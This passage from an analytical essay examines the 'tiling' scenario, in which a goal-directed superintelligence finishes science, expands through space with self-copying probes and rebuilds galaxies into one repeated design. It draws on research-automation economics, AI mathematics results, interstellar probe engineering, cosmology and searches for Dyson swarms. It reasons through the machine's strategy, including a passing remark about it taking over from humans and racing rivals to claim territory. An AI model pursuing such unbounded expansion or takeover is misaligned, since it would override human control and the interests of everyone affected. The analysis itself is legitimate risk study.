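In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones makes a similar calculation with money. He treats research as a set of tasks, some of which machines can do, and assumes that a slow task holds up the others to some degree. As machines get better at their tasks, each further improvement helps less, because those tasks take up a shrinking share of the budget.

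His model gives a more hopeful result than the calculation with time, because a laboratory can spend what it saves on the remaining tasks. Suppose people do everything at first, and then machines take over 80 percent of the tasks and do them perfectly at no cost. The laboratory can spend five times as much on each remaining task. If progress depends entirely on the slowest task, it becomes five times faster, as before. But if extra work on one task can partly make up for less on another, the gain can be larger. In one version of the model, progress follows the harmonic mean of the output on all tasks and can become at most 25 times faster.

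*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies the same idea to the American economy. If every task is essential, total output can't exceed the output of the remaining task, even with infinite output on all the others. In the paper's preliminary simulations, growth explodes only when machines take over the last task. That happens around 2060 even if the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has.

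People are the weak links in that model. Charles Jones (2026) writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which hypothesis to test. A superintelligence would decide that itself, and with capable robots it would not need people in the laboratory either. The only delays left would be those imposed by nature, and it is not obvious how long those are.

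### How much waiting is unavoidable?

Forethought answers that a mind with ample time to think would need fewer experiments. It could reanalyze data that people never fully used. It could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work designing one experiment, then analyze the results exhaustively. In some fields, such as materials science, it could often run a simulation instead.

It could also run experiments side by side, which can replace an impossibly long wait. Some theories predict that protons eventually decay. Physicists have shown that if protons decay in one much-discussed way, their average lifetime is more than 10³⁴ years, far longer than the age of the universe. They did this by watching the many protons in a tank of 50,000 tonnes of water in Japan, instead of watching one proton for that long. A superintelligence with a planet's worth of equipment could use this method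 far more often.

Forethought allows for the remaining delays by supposing that a century of progress would take ten times as much research effort as its equation suggests. But if some experiments have a minimum length, no amount of thinking could make the project shorter than that, so multiplying the effort is the wrong kind of allowance. Forethought also argues that slow fields matter little to the total, because enough progress in mathematics and computing could add up to a century's worth even with none in medicine or particle physics. This is a good argument about the overall amount of progress. But progress in mathematics can't make up for a missing part in a machine's probe, and the machine can't finish science while any field is making no progress.

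Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, expects superintelligence to remove many of today's bottlenecks and greatly speed up science, but also expects new bottlenecks to appear. He notes that science depends on many facts that someone has to observe, some over long periods. Robots could collect them faster and on a larger scale.

A superintelligence making paperclips would still have to wait for some tests of its own machinery, though it wouldn't need drug trials, the usual example of research that nobody can rush because long-term effects take years to observe. The nearest star beyond the Sun is 4.2 light-years away, so even at almost the speed of light, a test flight there and the message reporting the result would take about eight and a half years. Cotra's AI civilization might have a near-light-speed craft after two years, but it couldn't yet know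 whether one would survive the trip. It could learn about some of the dangers sooner, for example by firing dust at a probe in a laboratory.

### What simulation can't predict

Simulation is least useful for chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) uses the weather as an example. Simulations of the atmosphere work well for a few days, but after about ten days they are less accurate than a guess based on the local climate.

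Better measurements extend forecasts only a little. If errors double every day, halving the initial error extends the forecast by one day, and measuring a million times more precisely extends it by about 20. Quantum mechanics also limits how precisely anyone can measure the starting point. Heninger and Johnson argue that in some systems atomic-scale uncertainty soon grows large enough to see, and that no intelligence can then predict what will happen.

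Chaos slows discovery less than one might expect. In simple chaotic systems, the averages stay predictable even when the details don't. Someone designing an airplane wing needs to know how hard turbulence typically shakes it, not the path of every swirl of air. Heninger and Johnson warn that in more complicated systems, the averages themselves can shift unpredictably. A machine that depended on such a system would have to keep monitoring it. Heninger and Johnson are most interested in the human brain, where chaos might make people harder to manipulate. That could matter a great deal while the machine was taking over from us, but it would have little to do with how well the machine understood materials such as steel.

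### Experiments too large for one planet

Some questions may need equipment that won't fit on Earth. The European Space Agency plans to use three spacecraft 2.5 million kilometers apart to look for low-frequency gravitational waves, which detectors on the ground can't pick up.

Particle physics could require far more room. The Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, sends protons around a ring 27 kilometers long and collides them at an energy of 13.6 trillion electronvolts. With magnets of a given strength, the energy it can reach rises in proportion to the length of the ring. A ring around the equator would reach about 1,500 times the energy. But physicists expect gravity and quantum theory to merge at about 9 × 10¹⁴ times the collider's energy, and a ring that could reach it would be about 2,500 light-years around. Each proton would take 2,500 years to complete a lap. Even with magnets nearly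 a million times stronger, the ring would be as long as Neptune's orbit. (This ignores the energy that the protons would radiate as they circled, which would make the task harder still.)

A superintelligence would probably find a better method than a giant ring. It might learn the same physics from traces of the early universe, or from theory alone. If it found no better method, it would have to expand before it could finish science, which is the reverse of the order in the tiling scenario.

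The delay might not matter to a paperclip maker, since Carroll's everyday laws already cover most of what happens in a factory. But the machine could not be sure of that until it had done the experiment.

### Estimating one technology at a time

Epoch AI raised a more basic objection to these forecasts in July 2026. It finds it quite plausible that once AI systems do all AI research, they will soon leave human experts far behind. But the argument for sudden transformation also requires that enough of these systems could build nanotechnology or fast spacecraft within a couple of years. That assumes a shortage of able workers is the main thing holding technology back. Epoch AI points out that some technologies are harder to develop than others, as a nuclear weapon probably is compared with an axe, yet almost nobody has tested the assumption by estimating how difficult any particular technology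 is.

It proposes to fill the gap in three steps.

1. Choose a technology and define it precisely, such as a von Neumann probe that travels at a large fraction of the speed of light.
2. State some assumptions about the AI. For instance, each system might be able to do the job of any remote worker while running on a single H100 chip. One can also specify how many systems there are, how fast they think and what robots they control.
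3. Estimate how long they would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

The analyst can then vary the assumptions and see how much the answer changes. This is exploratory engineering with an explicit workforce added. Epoch AI knows of only one public example, Damon Binder's study of energy production after AI can do all human work. He designed a simple solar power system that robots could build, and found that it could double in size within weeks.

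Nobody knows how to model a superintelligence, but Epoch AI argues that we may not have to. If a billion AI systems as good as the best human experts could develop nanotechnology in a few years, then a billion smarter ones could too. The argument can't show that a superintelligence would be slow, though. If the expert-level systems would take a thousand years, we would learn only which assumption to debate, because a superintelligence might still be much quicker.

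Epoch AI also complains that people tend to measure AI's effects by economic growth. World output could rise a hundredfold without anyone reaching the stars. Forethought's century of progress could also happen without interstellar travel, for example if it consisted of better software.

### What AI has done in mathematics

Mathematics requires almost no experiments, so it should be one of the first subjects to speed up. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service. One manuscript claims to settle a question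 in operator algebras open since the 1940s.

Mathematicians have confirmed only part of this. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but thinks some contain errors, possibly serious.

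OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts one day after publication because of a wrong sign, as Infobae reported in *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The mistake invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI revised another fourteen. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his area and found seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof.

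Even a Lean proof needs some human checking, because a computer can confirm that the proof is valid but not that it proves what the paper says. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe fluids, together with a proof in Lean. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge compared the paper with the Lean proof and found that they do not match. Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem also allege that OpenAI used their data and ideas, which the company denies.

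On October 26, OpenAI claimed three more results and released two of them for experts to examine. The third concerns the mathematical foundations of particle physics. OpenAI is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of physicists decides whether it is correct.

One of the two it released, a claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, bears directly on how fast a superintelligence could search for designs. The hypothesis is that, for certain search problems, the time needed by even the best method grows exponentially with the size of the problem. If the disproof is right, a faster method exists for large problems, though it might still be too slow to use. As we saw with proteins, the speed of a search depends heavily on whether it can avoid checking every possibility.

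This record is good evidence for the speed premise in mathematics. Even if a third of the manuscripts turned out to be wrong, a model that settles long-standing questions in a few hours of computing works much faster than people do. We can't calculate the model's success rate, because OpenAI chose which results to publish and Sutherland has had to ask for a list of the problems it failed to solve. The delay now comes from people checking the proofs, but a superintelligence would not have to wait for us to understand its work.

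### AI research and the laboratory

The forecasts depend even more on whether AI can improve AI. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether this process has become self-reinforcing. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests. Suppose a gain of one point raises research effort by a fraction r. They roughly estimate that this would eventually make AI algorithms more efficient by the same fraction, adding about 6.5 × r points to the index. If 6.5 × r is greater than one, which requires r to exceed about 15 percent, each gain leads to a larger one and progress accelerates without more people or computing power.

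Cunningham and colleagues estimate that r has recently averaged about 9 percent. Anthropic's best models gained 16 points after February 2025, and its engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, which is about 9 percent a point, compounded. The researchers think the engineers probably overstated the gain, which would make the true average lower. But AI became much more useful over that period, and the researchers think r is rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

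They also point out that AI's research skills are uneven. Leading models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimization problem, but often fail at complicated debugging. They expect that research will probably speed up first in subjects where a computer can check the answer quickly, such as software and mathematics, while messier subjects lag behind. A machine could then be far ahead of us in algebra but only a little ahead in metallurgy.

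The best-known success in laboratory science is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Forethought notes that researchers have used it to predict more than 200 million structures, which would in some ways have taken millions of years of researchers' work to determine by experiment.

AlphaFold saved scientists an enormous number of experiments because it learned from well over 100,000 structures that they had already measured and had been collecting in a shared archive since 1971. In a subject with no such archive, a superintelligence would first have to take the measurements itself.

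## Expansion through space, and when to stop learning and start building

A superintelligence could begin spreading through space long before it had finished science. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) estimate that a civilization that collected the Sun's light would need at most about six hours of it to send probes to every galaxy the probes could reach. Their plan relies on machines that nobody has built but that known physics seems to allow.

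They assume that future engineers will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature and automate any task that people can perform. The first assumption allows for self-copying machines, since bacteria and acorns already build copies of themselves. The second means that a small mining operation could grow to the size of a planet with nobody running it.

### From Mercury to other galaxies

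The plan starts with one square kilometer of solar panels on Mercury. They power machines that mine the planet and launch the material into space, where factories turn it into mirrors and generators orbiting the Sun. These collectors beam power back to Mercury, which speeds up the mining. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the collected sunlight becomes usable power, that a tenth of that power goes into lifting material, and that each load of material takes five years to become a working collector. On these assumptions, taking Mercury apart takes 31 years, and most of the material is removed in the last four.

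The Sun gives off enough energy in about 80 minutes to pull Mercury apart against its own gravity, which takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules.

The result is a Dyson swarm. Its collectors orbit separately, so none of them has to be very strong. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere as wide as the planet's orbit, comes to 3.9 kilograms per square meter. That is equivalent to a sheet of iron half a millimeter thick, and mirrors could be far thinner.

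The swarm then powers launchers that fire probes at other galaxies. Each probe carries a replicator, the part that makes the copies, which Armstrong and Sandberg expect to weigh 30 grams. Their guess falls between a detailed 1980 design that weighed 500 tonnes and the smallest proposed molecular assembler, which would weigh less than a bacterium. They chose 30 grams partly because an acorn can weigh one gram and still grow into a tree that makes more acorns.

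A probe needs fuel to stop but not to get up to speed, because a launcher that stays behind accelerates it. By the relativistic version of Tsiolkovsky's rocket equation, a probe slowing down from speed v must start with exp(artanh(v/c) ÷ (u/c)) times its final mass, where u is its exhaust speed and c is the speed of light. Small changes in exhaust speed therefore greatly change the starting mass.

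| | Fission rocket | Fusion rocket | Antimatter rocket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch speed | 50% of light speed | 80% | 99% |
| Exhaust speed | 4% of light speed | 8% | 57% |
| Mass of each probe | 35 tonnes | 15 tonnes | 5 kg |
| Greatest distance reached | 4.0 billion light-years | 7.6 billion | 13.3 billion |
| Galaxies within reach | 116 million | 762 million | 4.1 billion |
| Probes sent to each galaxy | 2 | 2 | 40 |
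| Total energy | 1.1 × 10²⁹ joules | 1.4 × 10³⁰ | 5.3 × 10²⁹ |
| Time for the swarm to supply it | 30 minutes | 6 hours | 2.3 hours |
| The same with 500-tonne replicators | 938 years | 11,400 years | 4,390 years |

The last row shows that the plan doesn't depend on the 30-gram guess. Even with the heaviest replicator, the swarm would need only thousands of years, which is very little compared with a journey lasting billions.

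When a probe arrives, it lands on an asteroid or planet, copies itself, builds a new swarm and launches probes at nearly every star in its galaxy at once. Armstrong and Sandberg reject the usual picture of colonists hopping from star to star. A coasting probe uses no more fuel to reach a distant galaxy than a near one, so two or three generations of probes could reach almost every star.

### What nobody has built yet

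The plan breaks no known law of physics, but most of its machinery exists only on paper.

| Step | What supports it | What nobody has demonstrated |
|---|---|---|
| Dismantling Mercury | The Sun supplies ample energy | Mines and factories that multiply without people |
| Building the swarm | Separate collectors can orbit a star | Making and steering them in such numbers |
| Launching | Magnetic fields and light can both accelerate objects | Bringing even a gram to half the speed of light |
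| Coasting | An object in empty space keeps moving | A machine that still works after a billion years |
| Slowing down | Fission, fusion and antimatter all release enough energy | A rocket that uses any of them this efficiently |
| Copying | Living things do it | A small machine that does it on an asteroid |

A launcher that accelerated a probe at 10,000 times the Earth's gravity would have to be about 140 million kilometers long to bring it to half the speed of light. That is nearly the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest pushing the probes with lasers or particle beams instead, which would avoid the need for such a long launcher.

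They consider their figures for rockets and dust the weakest part of the design. The fission rocket has to use 90 percent of the energy in its uranium. If it used only 50 percent, the probe's mass would rise from about 31 tonnes to about 3,400, according to the rocket equation.

At 99 percent of light speed, a dust grain weighing about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that about 31 probes would have to leave for each of the most distant galaxies for one to survive the trip, and they round this up to 40. The number grows exponentially with the amount of dust. If large grains were ten times as common, each galaxy would need about 700 trillion.

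Their dust calculation also assumes that a probe can fold itself down to a cross-section of one square centimeter. This is easy enough to imagine for a probe of a few kilograms, but 35 tonnes of solid uranium with that cross-section would be 18 kilometers long.

Engineers might get around each of these problems. A probe could carry a shield, brake against the target galaxy's magnetic field with a magnetic sail, or travel more slowly. Armstrong and Sandberg count on neither the shield nor the sail. Their calculation gives us good reason to think some kind of intergalactic probe is possible, but much less reason to trust its speeds. The tiling scenario doesn't depend on those speeds, since a machine whose probes reached only 10 percent of light speed could still rebuild millions of galaxies.

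### How quickly robots could build the swarm

In *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, Damon Binder separately estimates how fast such an industry could grow, using a design for robot-built solar power. He starts from the energy payback time, which is how long a power system takes to generate the energy used to make it. An economy that runs on solar panels can't double in much less time than this. Today's panels have a payback time of about a year, largely because manufacturers build them to survive 25 years outdoors.

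Binder's system needs to last only a year, because in an industry that doubles every few months, most of the equipment is always new. With batteries and 1,000-kilometer power lines, it takes about ten days to generate the energy used to build it. Counting the factories and their construction time, the system could double in about 16 days. Across his designs, the doubling time ranges from about ten days to a month, even if every delivery between steps takes twelve days.

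His system needs plentiful robot workers and a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale. He also warns that robots and computer chips may be harder to multiply than solar panels because they have long supply chains. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates from data on American industry that the output of a fully automated economy as a whole could double roughly once a year.

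We can apply both rates to Mercury. Going from one square kilometer of panels to a complete swarm takes about 55 doublings.

| Time per doubling | Time to build the swarm |
|---|---|
| 16 days (Binder's solar industry) | 2.4 years |
| 7 months (implied by Armstrong and Sandberg) | 31 years |
| 1 year (Binder's whole economy) | 55 years |

Binder's figures are for the Earth. Sunlight is nearly seven times stronger on Mercury, but there is no industry there, and the machines have to lift what they mine into space. Cotra's forecast of near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two therefore looks too fast unless robots and launchers can multiply as quickly as solar panels, or the first craft need only a small part of the swarm. Still, even the time in the slowest row is shorter than a human lifetime.

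### The reachable universe

The reachable universe is finite because space is expanding. Gravity holds each galaxy together and keeps ours bound to its nearest neighbors, which astronomers call the Local Group. Everything farther away is receding from us, and the expansion is accelerating, so even light that left Earth today would never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance.

Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts that distance at 16.5 billion light-years, measured in today's distances. The region within it contains about 20 billion galaxies, fewer than 5 percent of those we can observe. Its radius shrinks by about a light-year each year, so about three more galaxies, roughly one in 5 billion, move out of reach annually.

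| Delay before setting out | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | 0.02% |
| 100 million years | 2% |
| 1 billion years | 20% |
| 10 billion years | 80% |
| 150 billion years | All but the Local Group |

These shares are nearly the same for probes moving at 2 percent of light speed or faster, but the number of galaxies they can reach depends heavily on speed. A probe that sustains half the speed of light can travel half as far as light can, so it can reach only an eighth of the volume. At a tenth of light speed, it can reach a thousandth.

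Armstrong and Sandberg get lower totals partly because their probes coast. The expansion of space gradually slows a coasting object relative to the galaxies it passes, so a probe launched at half the speed of light gets only about half as far as one that keeps restoring its speed. They also count fewer galaxies. Their count is based on the 170 billion bright galaxies that *A Map of the Universe* estimates for the whole observable universe, while Ord estimates 400 billion of all kinds.

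All these figures are based on the assumption that dark energy, which drives the acceleration, has the same strength everywhere and always. Ord notes that some evidence casts doubt on the standard model of cosmology. If the acceleration stopped, there might be no final limit on which galaxies a probe could reach, and waiting would put even fewer of them out of reach.

### Is it worth waiting for a faster probe?

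Suppose a machine can launch a probe today at half the speed of light, or do research for 1,000 years and launch one at 0.9 times the speed of light. When the fast probe leaves, the slow one is 500 light-years ahead. The fast probe gains 0.4 light-years every year, so it catches up after 1,250 years, at a distance of 1,125 light-years. It would be the first to reach anything farther away, including Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, which is 2.5 million light-years away.

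Much smaller improvements would also be worth the wait. If the machine waits T years to raise its speed from v₁ to v₂, both as fractions of the speed of light, it arrives sooner at every destination more than T × v₁ × v₂/(v₂ − v₁) light-years away. If 1,000 years of research raised the speed only from 0.5 to 0.501, the later probe would overtake one launched at the start about 250,000 light-years out, a tenth of the way to Andromeda.

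Faster probes also reach more galaxies. By Ord's rule, increasing their speed from 50% to 90% of the speed of light raises the number nearly sixfold, while a delay of 1,000 years loses only one galaxy in 5 million.

The machine could also do both. Armstrong and Sandberg's slowest fleet uses half an hour of the swarm's output, so the machine could launch it at once and send a faster one later. The slow probes would reach the nearest stars first, and the fast ones would overtake them on the way to more distant destinations.

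Suppose, though, that the machine had to finish its research before launching anything and could never improve its designs afterward. It would lose one part in 5 billion of what it could reach with each year of delay, so it should keep researching until another year would improve its results by less than that. The stopping point depends on how quickly discoveries lose value. We can calculate it for two of the cases we used earlier to weigh discoveries, and for one in which the value falls faster.

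| Value of the nth year of research | Best time to stop and launch |
|---|---|
| Half as much as the year before | After about 32 years |
| 1/n² | After about 55,000 years |
| 1/n | After about 240 million years |

In the last case, the machine would give up about 5 percent of the reachable universe and still gain more than it lost. A machine that has to choose between learning and expanding can therefore finish a great deal of science first, as the tiling scenario assumes. If its research soon stopped yielding much, it would start expanding within decades.

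A civilization loses more by delaying if it has competitors. Olson (2016), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, calculates how much territory a young civilization could still claim if it saw another one already spreading. In almost every case, it would lose some territory. If technology allowed both to travel faster, the newcomer would benefit only up to a point, beyond which the other's head start would matter more.

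The effect of a delay depends on how close the rival is. If two powers in different galaxies expand toward each other at 0.9 times the speed of light, and one waits an extra 1,000 years, their border ends up 450 light-years closer to it, which is trivial on the scale of the distance between galaxies. But if two machines on Earth launch equally fast probes and the first to arrive keeps the galaxy, the machine that launches a day earlier gets all of it. A superintelligence with a close competitor would have a strong reason to launch whatever probes it had right away.

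### How much to spend on research

A machine also has to decide how much of its matter and energy to use for research. Suppose it spends a share f of its resources on research and expects this to improve the results from the rest by a fraction g. Research pays if

(1 − f) × (1 + g) > 1

So g has to be greater than f/(1 − f). A machine that spends 1 percent of its resources needs an improvement of just over 1 percent, and one that spends half has to double its results.

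A machine with vast resources could run a very large research program using only a tiny share of them. Ord estimates that humanity controls about 12 trillion watts, while the Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts. A machine with all of the Sun's output could spend as much power on research as humanity now uses for everything, and would gain overall if the research improved its results by more than about one part in 30 trillion.

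The rule assumes that twice the resources produce twice the value, which is true of paperclips. It also assumes that the loss and the gain from research apply to the same amount of resources, but research may use up one star and improve what the machine does with all the others. The reachable universe has between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars, so a machine that permanently set aside the solar system for research would give up a negligible fraction of its material. It might therefore never stop doing research, although the best share of resources to devote to it shrinks as discoveries become less valuable.

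### Sending discoveries after the probes

A probe can launch without all the information it will eventually need, because radio and laser signals travel at the speed of light and can overtake it.

If a machine launches a probe at 0.9 times the speed of light and makes a discovery a year later, a signal describing the discovery can reach the probe nine light-years from home. If the discovery comes 1,000 years after launch, the signal reaches the probe at 9,000 light-years. A probe at this speed needs about 2.8 million years to reach Andromeda, while a signal needs 2.5 million. The machine could therefore keep working on its design for almost 280,000 years after launch and still get the latest version to Andromeda by the time the probe arrives. At 99 percent of light speed, it would have about 25,000 years.

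A 30-gram probe probably couldn't pick up a faint signal in flight, but it could build an antenna after landing. The machine would have to keep repeating its message, since anything that arrived before the antenna was ready would be lost. The probe would also need a way to check who had sent the message, or a rival could send it new instructions.

Signals sent after launch can improve what a probe builds, but they can't change how fast it left. So the machine should do its research on launchers and engines before launching, and can leave most other questions until later. That includes the design of the tile, as long as the goal itself is settled.

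Communication gets harder with distance. Ord points out that we could send a probe and get an answer back only from galaxies within half the radius of the reachable universe, about 2 billion of them. Colonies farther away could hear from home for a while, but their replies would never reach it, and in about 150 billion years each group of galaxies will be cut off from the rest. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sandberg noted that one side of an intergalactic civilization might learn of the other's discoveries only a billion years later. Colonies would therefore have to do some of their own research, and might become different from one another.

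Building later may also allow more computation. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit, called Landauer's limit, falls with temperature, and the universe is getting colder. Ord calculates that in about 500 billion years the faint radiation that fills space will be a trillion times colder than it is now, so the same energy could in principle erase a trillion times as many bits. A superintelligence trying to maximize computation might claim its galaxies early, store their energy and do most of its computing long after it had stopped expanding. Ord warns that hardware may not work reliably at such temperatures, and other researchers have questioned the strategy.

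A probe that reached a star and waited a million years for a better design would waste some starlight, but that is a tiny part of the energy in the star's mass. Nearly all of the star's matter would still be there after the wait.

A goal-directed machine would therefore usually learn enough to make good probes, launch them and continue its research at home, while putting off anything it couldn't easily undo. It would have to finish its research before building only if it couldn't send designs to its colonies safely, or if some mistake would be impossible to correct later. If some experiments need equipment larger than a solar system, it would have to expand to finish its research.

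This changes the order of events in the tiling scenario but not the final state, as long as little useful is eventually left to discover. Before reaching that state, many regions might go through several designs or stay unfinished for a very long time.

### Looking for rebuilt galaxies

If expansion is this easy, someone else might already have done it. Armstrong and Sandberg ran their calculation backward to find how many galaxies could have sent probes that would have reached us by now. They found about 2.6 million galaxies for probes that left two billion years ago at half the speed of light, and 388 million for probes that left five billion years ago at 99 percent of light speed.

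Nobody has seen a rebuilt galaxy. Machines that use starlight have to get rid of waste heat, so a galaxy full of Dyson swarms would be dim in visible light and bright in infrared. In 2015 a team led by Roger Griffith searched infrared images of about 100,000 galaxies and found none that seemed to be turning more than 85 percent of its starlight into waste heat. Such searches cover only a limited distance, but Olson's *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2015) points out that a civilization that started farther away would become visible if it spread into the searched region.

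Astronomers have also looked for single swarms closer to Earth. Project Hephaistos, at Uppsala University, checked about 5 million stars within roughly 1,000 light-years and announced seven candidates in 2024. All were red dwarfs (small, dim stars) that seemed to give off more infrared light than expected. If swarms caused the excess, they would be capturing about 7 to 17 percent of the starlight.

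The candidates have since become much less promising. Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, found that the stars are ordinary red dwarfs and saw no sign that they are young enough to have the thick dust that surrounds many new stars, which left the extra infrared unexplained. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, then observed two of the seven with the James Webb Space Telescope and found that in both cases the infrared came from a distant, dusty galaxy almost directly behind the star. The older telescope that supplied the original data had blurred the star and galaxy together.

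The other five may well have the same explanation. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) compares where each star appears in visible light with where the infrared comes from, and finds a shift for most of the candidates. It also cites an estimate by the astronomer Andrew Blain that such galaxies are common enough to account for all seven by chance.

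Even if we found no nearby swarms, we would learn little about the tiling scenario, because the search covered about one in 50,000 of our galaxy's stars. A tiling machine also would not enclose a few stars and leave most alone, and we already know that nothing has rebuilt our neighborhood, because sunlight still reaches Earth.

The absence of rebuilt galaxies seems more informative. However, we can't infer that expansion is rare from the fact that no machine has rebuilt the Earth, because nobody would be here to notice if one had. Suppose one galaxy in a million had produced a machine that started expanding two billion years ago at half the speed of light. We would expect two or three of them to have reached us, with about an 8 percent chance of none, but any observers on Earth would still find that it had not been rebuilt.

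The economist Robin Hanson and three colleagues use this point in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021). They call aliens loud if they spread fast, last a long time and visibly change the space they occupy, and quiet otherwise. Their model has three parameters: how fast loud aliens spread, how often they appear, and how many hard steps evolution must take to produce advanced life. A hard step is a change so unlikely that it never happens on most planets in the time available.

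If there are n hard steps, the chance that a planet has completed them all grows roughly as the nth power of the time available. Hanson and colleagues cite estimates of n between three and nine. If n is six, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long has 64 times the chance. Some small stars will burn for trillions of years, so we might expect most advanced life to appear in the far future, but we appeared after only 13.8 billion years. Hanson and colleagues explain this by proposing that loud aliens will eventually fill the universe, so a civilization can only evolve in unoccupied space if it does so early.

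The model shows that an empty sky is compatible with easy expansion, but not that anyone is expanding, since our early arrival could have other explanations. For example, planets around small stars may be poor places for life, however long the stars last.

Faster expansion would also give us less time to see it before it reached us. If a machine set out from a billion light-years away at half the speed of light, we would first see it after a billion years, when its probes were halfway here, and they would take another billion years to arrive. At 99 percent of light speed, they would arrive only about 10 million years after we first saw the machine. The lack of any visible expansion is therefore fairly good evidence against slow expanders nearby but poor evidence against fast ones.

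Some expanders might not be visible. Ord describes how a civilization could hide by delaying detectable work in each galaxy until light from that work could no longer warn anyone ahead. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a civilization might scatter probes only to stop others from claiming the universe, and leave the stars as they are. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that the lack of visible galaxy-sized industry makes loud civilizations unlikely but can't exclude machines that spread quietly, and recommends looking for artifacts in places like the Moon. But tiling is hard to hide once it is under way, because a machine that rebuilds every star it reaches gives off heat.

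The empty sky could mean that technological life is extremely rare, that expansion is harder than it looks, or that expanders started too recently or are spreading too fast for us to see them. Each of these could be true whether or not science can be finished. A rebuilt region might provide evidence, if astronomers ever found one. They could compare the galaxies near its center, which the builders would have reached first, with those at its edge, reached most recently. If both gave off the same kind of light after allowing for age and distance, that would suggest the design had stopped changing.

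## Whether the result would be uniform

A region could stop changing and still contain many different designs. The tiling scenario rules this out with its last two premises, that the machine's goal stays fixed and that one repeated pattern serves that goal best.

### When a maximizer repeats itself

Suppose a machine values each thing it builds independently of everything else it builds, and tries to maximize the total value. It would then choose the design that yields the most value per unit of resources. If one design yields 10 units of value per tonne of matter and the next best yields 9.9, every tonne used for the second design loses 0.1 units. The machine would therefore use all the matter for the first design, even though that design is only 1 percent better.

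Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* reaches the same conclusion about moral views on which value grows in proportion to resources. The most efficient arrangement might be a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube, or a planet with a long history. If it were a planet, each tile could contain as much variety as the Earth, and only someone who compared planets would notice the repetition.

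A machine can face diminishing returns and still make only one kind of thing. Suppose it values a set of paperclips at the square root of their number. Each new clip adds less than the one before, but more clips are still better, so the machine keeps making the most efficient kind. It would split its resources between designs only if it were unsure which one counted toward its goal. If it thought two designs equally likely to be the right one, making only one would give it a 50 percent chance of the full value, while making half of each would guarantee 71 percent of it.

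Variety increases total value when each additional copy of a design adds less than the one before. Suppose n copies of a design are worth √n, whatever else exists. A billion copies of one design are then worth about 32,000, while a thousand copies each of a million equally good designs are worth about 32 million, a thousand times as much for the same number of objects. If the machine has only two designs, and one is worth 10 percent less than the other for the same number of copies, it still maximizes total value by devoting about 45 percent of its output to the worse one.

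Most theories of what makes a population good don't value variety in this way. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, explains why they favor copies. It starts with a world full of excellent but very different lives. Raising every life to the level of the best one, while keeping them all different, improves the world because some people are better off and nobody is worse off. Replacing everyone with a copy of the person who was originally best off then leaves the same number of people at the same level, so the world is equally good under a theory based only on levels of welfare. Under such a theory, the world of copies must therefore be better than the original varied world.

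MacAskill rejects this result and argues that value also depends on how widely welfare is spread across different kinds of experience. In his view, an experience contributes value to its own type and to similar types, and each type's contribution has a ceiling. (The "saturation" in his title refers to value, not discovery.) In a simplified version with nine types, endless copies of one experience can bring total value close to 6 at most, while a varied population can approach 9.

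Some goals reward variety that hardly anyone would notice. MacAskill considered a theory on which only distinct experiences count, so an exact copy adds nothing. In replies to readers, he objects that the best future under this theory would be a huge number of almost identical lives that differ in tiny, unimportant ways. From far away, that future would look the same as tiling. He also reports that some readers think a world of exact copies is best.

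A machine that values variety might still make every galaxy alike. With a million good designs, it could put the whole assortment in each galaxy or put different designs in different galaxies. If its goal depends only on how many of each design exist in total, the two plans are equally good. If it judges each galaxy separately, it will repeat the best assortment in every galaxy.

One machine can also have several goals. If it maximizes the number of paperclips plus the number of staples, it will make only whichever takes fewer resources. If it maximizes the product of the two numbers, and both items take the same resources, it will make equal amounts of each. Forethought suggests that the value of the future might work like a product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. A universe of happy, free clones could then fall far short of the best possible one. If several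 owners with different goals divide up space, each can tile its share with something different.

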